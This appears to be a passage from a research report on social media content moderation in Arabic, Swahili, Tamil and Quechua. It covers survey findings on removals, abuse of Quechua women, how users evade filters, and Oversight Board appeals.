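Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) asked users directly in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The report covers the same four languages as the specialist interviews by Shahid and colleagues: Arabic in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia; Swahili in Kenya and Tanzania; Tamil in India and Sri Lanka; and Quechua in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia.

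Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators. They also held focus groups with 25 users and creators, and roundtables with 39 language technology experts. The respondent counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Language | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
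|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Swahili | 143 | 22% | 50% | 76% |

In every language, most users worried about hate speech, but their experience of removals varied a lot. Swahili speakers reported the fewest removals. This could mean that platforms made fewer mistakes in Swahili, or that they enforced their rules less often and also missed more abuse.

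The survey can't show how many removals were wrong, since some users may have broken the rules. It also has no English-speaking comparison group. Local digital rights organisations distributed it, so people who had experienced trouble with moderation may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still good evidence that many users expect unfair treatment. About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion.

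Government pressure may explain some of the removals of Tamil posts. Officials in countries where people speak Tamil have gained more legal power to demand removals, and several users suspected that this was why posts about politicians had disappeared. Mass reporting is another possible cause. Groups of users in North Africa and East Africa organise to report the same post or page until the platform removes it, sometimes because it is harmful and sometimes to silence an opponent.

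Some unequal treatment is deliberate. TikTok moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. Other platforms apply nearly the same rules everywhere, and those rules can fail to cover some kinds of harm. Tamil speakers said American companies failed to act on caste-based harassment because their policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic, so a model enforcing those policies couldn't be expected to catch it.

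The moderators' working conditions also make errors likely. Some said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift with an hour's break. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect. Moderators' decisions often become training data, so models can learn their mistakes.

### Quechua women

Quechua is a group of Indigenous languages with about ten million speakers in South America. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) studied abuse of women who post in Quechua. He reanalysed the earlier project's 15 interviews and its survey of 161 Quechua speakers, and collected 28,625 comments on videos by six women with large followings on TikTok or YouTube.

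Among survey respondents who described content they had reported to a platform, 27.5% of women and 4.5% of men mentioned sexual content or harassment. One creator said platforms screened certain words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua, so she filtered the comments on her videos herself. Other interviewees described racist abuse in Spanish. Quechua women can therefore face abuse in Spanish, a well-resourced language, as well as in Quechua.

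Thakur used a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on English and Spanish posts to estimate how common the abuse was. The model flagged 15.3% of all comments. But 30.5% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, a language he didn't expect the model to handle well. When he excluded those comments and counted only confident flags, the share fell to 5.9%.

Even the 5.9% figure is uncertain. The model labelled only 69% of its validation posts correctly, and most of the comments it labelled as misogynistic threats were questions about where the woman lived or was at the time. Such a question from a stranger can be frightening or harmless. The study may also understate the problem, because it couldn't include comments that the platforms had already removed. The interviews and individual comments document the abuse, but the estimate of its frequency comes from a model with some of the same weaknesses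 as the platforms' own.

The interviews give better evidence on why moderation fails. Companies wrote their policies in English, translated them into Spanish, and asked moderators to adapt them to Quechua. One moderator said that hate in Indigenous languages is often expressed in a whole phrase, while the company was looking for single words. When a term had no equivalent, she had to write a report arguing that the Quechua phrase broke the same rule as a Spanish one. A better model would help little if companies kept giving it a list of translated Spanish insults.

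### Changing what people write

Users of all four languages that Elswah and colleagues studied try to get around moderation. North African users replace letters with numbers, write Arabic without its dots, or use a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Tamil users put asterisks or spaces inside words and blur symbols connected with Sri Lanka's civil war. Some users censor themselves by avoiding certain words altogether.

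The tactics are documented, but the survey measured fear of being silenced, not how often people decided against posting. Users also may not know what triggered a removal, so they may avoid a word that no system flags.

Altered spelling also makes moderation harder. A model trained on standard spelling may miss both an activist's news report and an abuser's threat if they are misspelled to evade moderation. If developers train the model to recognise the altered spellings, it may remove the activist's posts again unless it can also distinguish reporting from abuse.

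Some Quechua speakers write in Quechua what they expect platforms to remove in Spanish. The lack of moderation gives them more freedom to speak, but it also leaves up insults that others write about them in Quechua. Lowering the miss rate would therefore help many Quechua speakers only if the platform also kept wrongful removals low.

### Who gets to appeal?

Users can't easily challenge a removal if they don't know which rule they supposedly broke. Elswah and colleagues found that platforms often fail to translate their policies or to cover the local context fully. In North Africa and parts of East Africa, civil society groups pass complaints directly to company staff, though companies may respond slowly or not at all. Users in many other countries don't have this help.

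Few disputes reach the Oversight Board. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala (2026) analysed 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025. Appeals come mainly from North America and Europe and rarely from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board partly makes up for this when it chooses cases (80 of the 147 came from the Global South), but this can't help people who never appeal.

Chala found no clear sign that the Board treats languages differently once it fully reviews a case. Among 72 such cases with a definite result, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of those counted as English and 73% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

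Summary decisions, in which Meta reverses itself after the Board selects a case, made up 49% of the cases counted as English and 28% of those in other languages. Chala concludes that language affects how cases move through the Board, but the evidence is weak. Only 18 cases were known to be in English, and Chala also counted as English another 75 with no identifiable language. Summary decisions contain less detail, so they may be less likely to mention the language, and this alone could produce the gap.

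It is also unclear which route is better for users. A summary decision can be quicker, but a full review includes recommendations that could prevent the same mistake from affecting others. Even a successful appeal may come too late for someone whose post was about an election or a protest.
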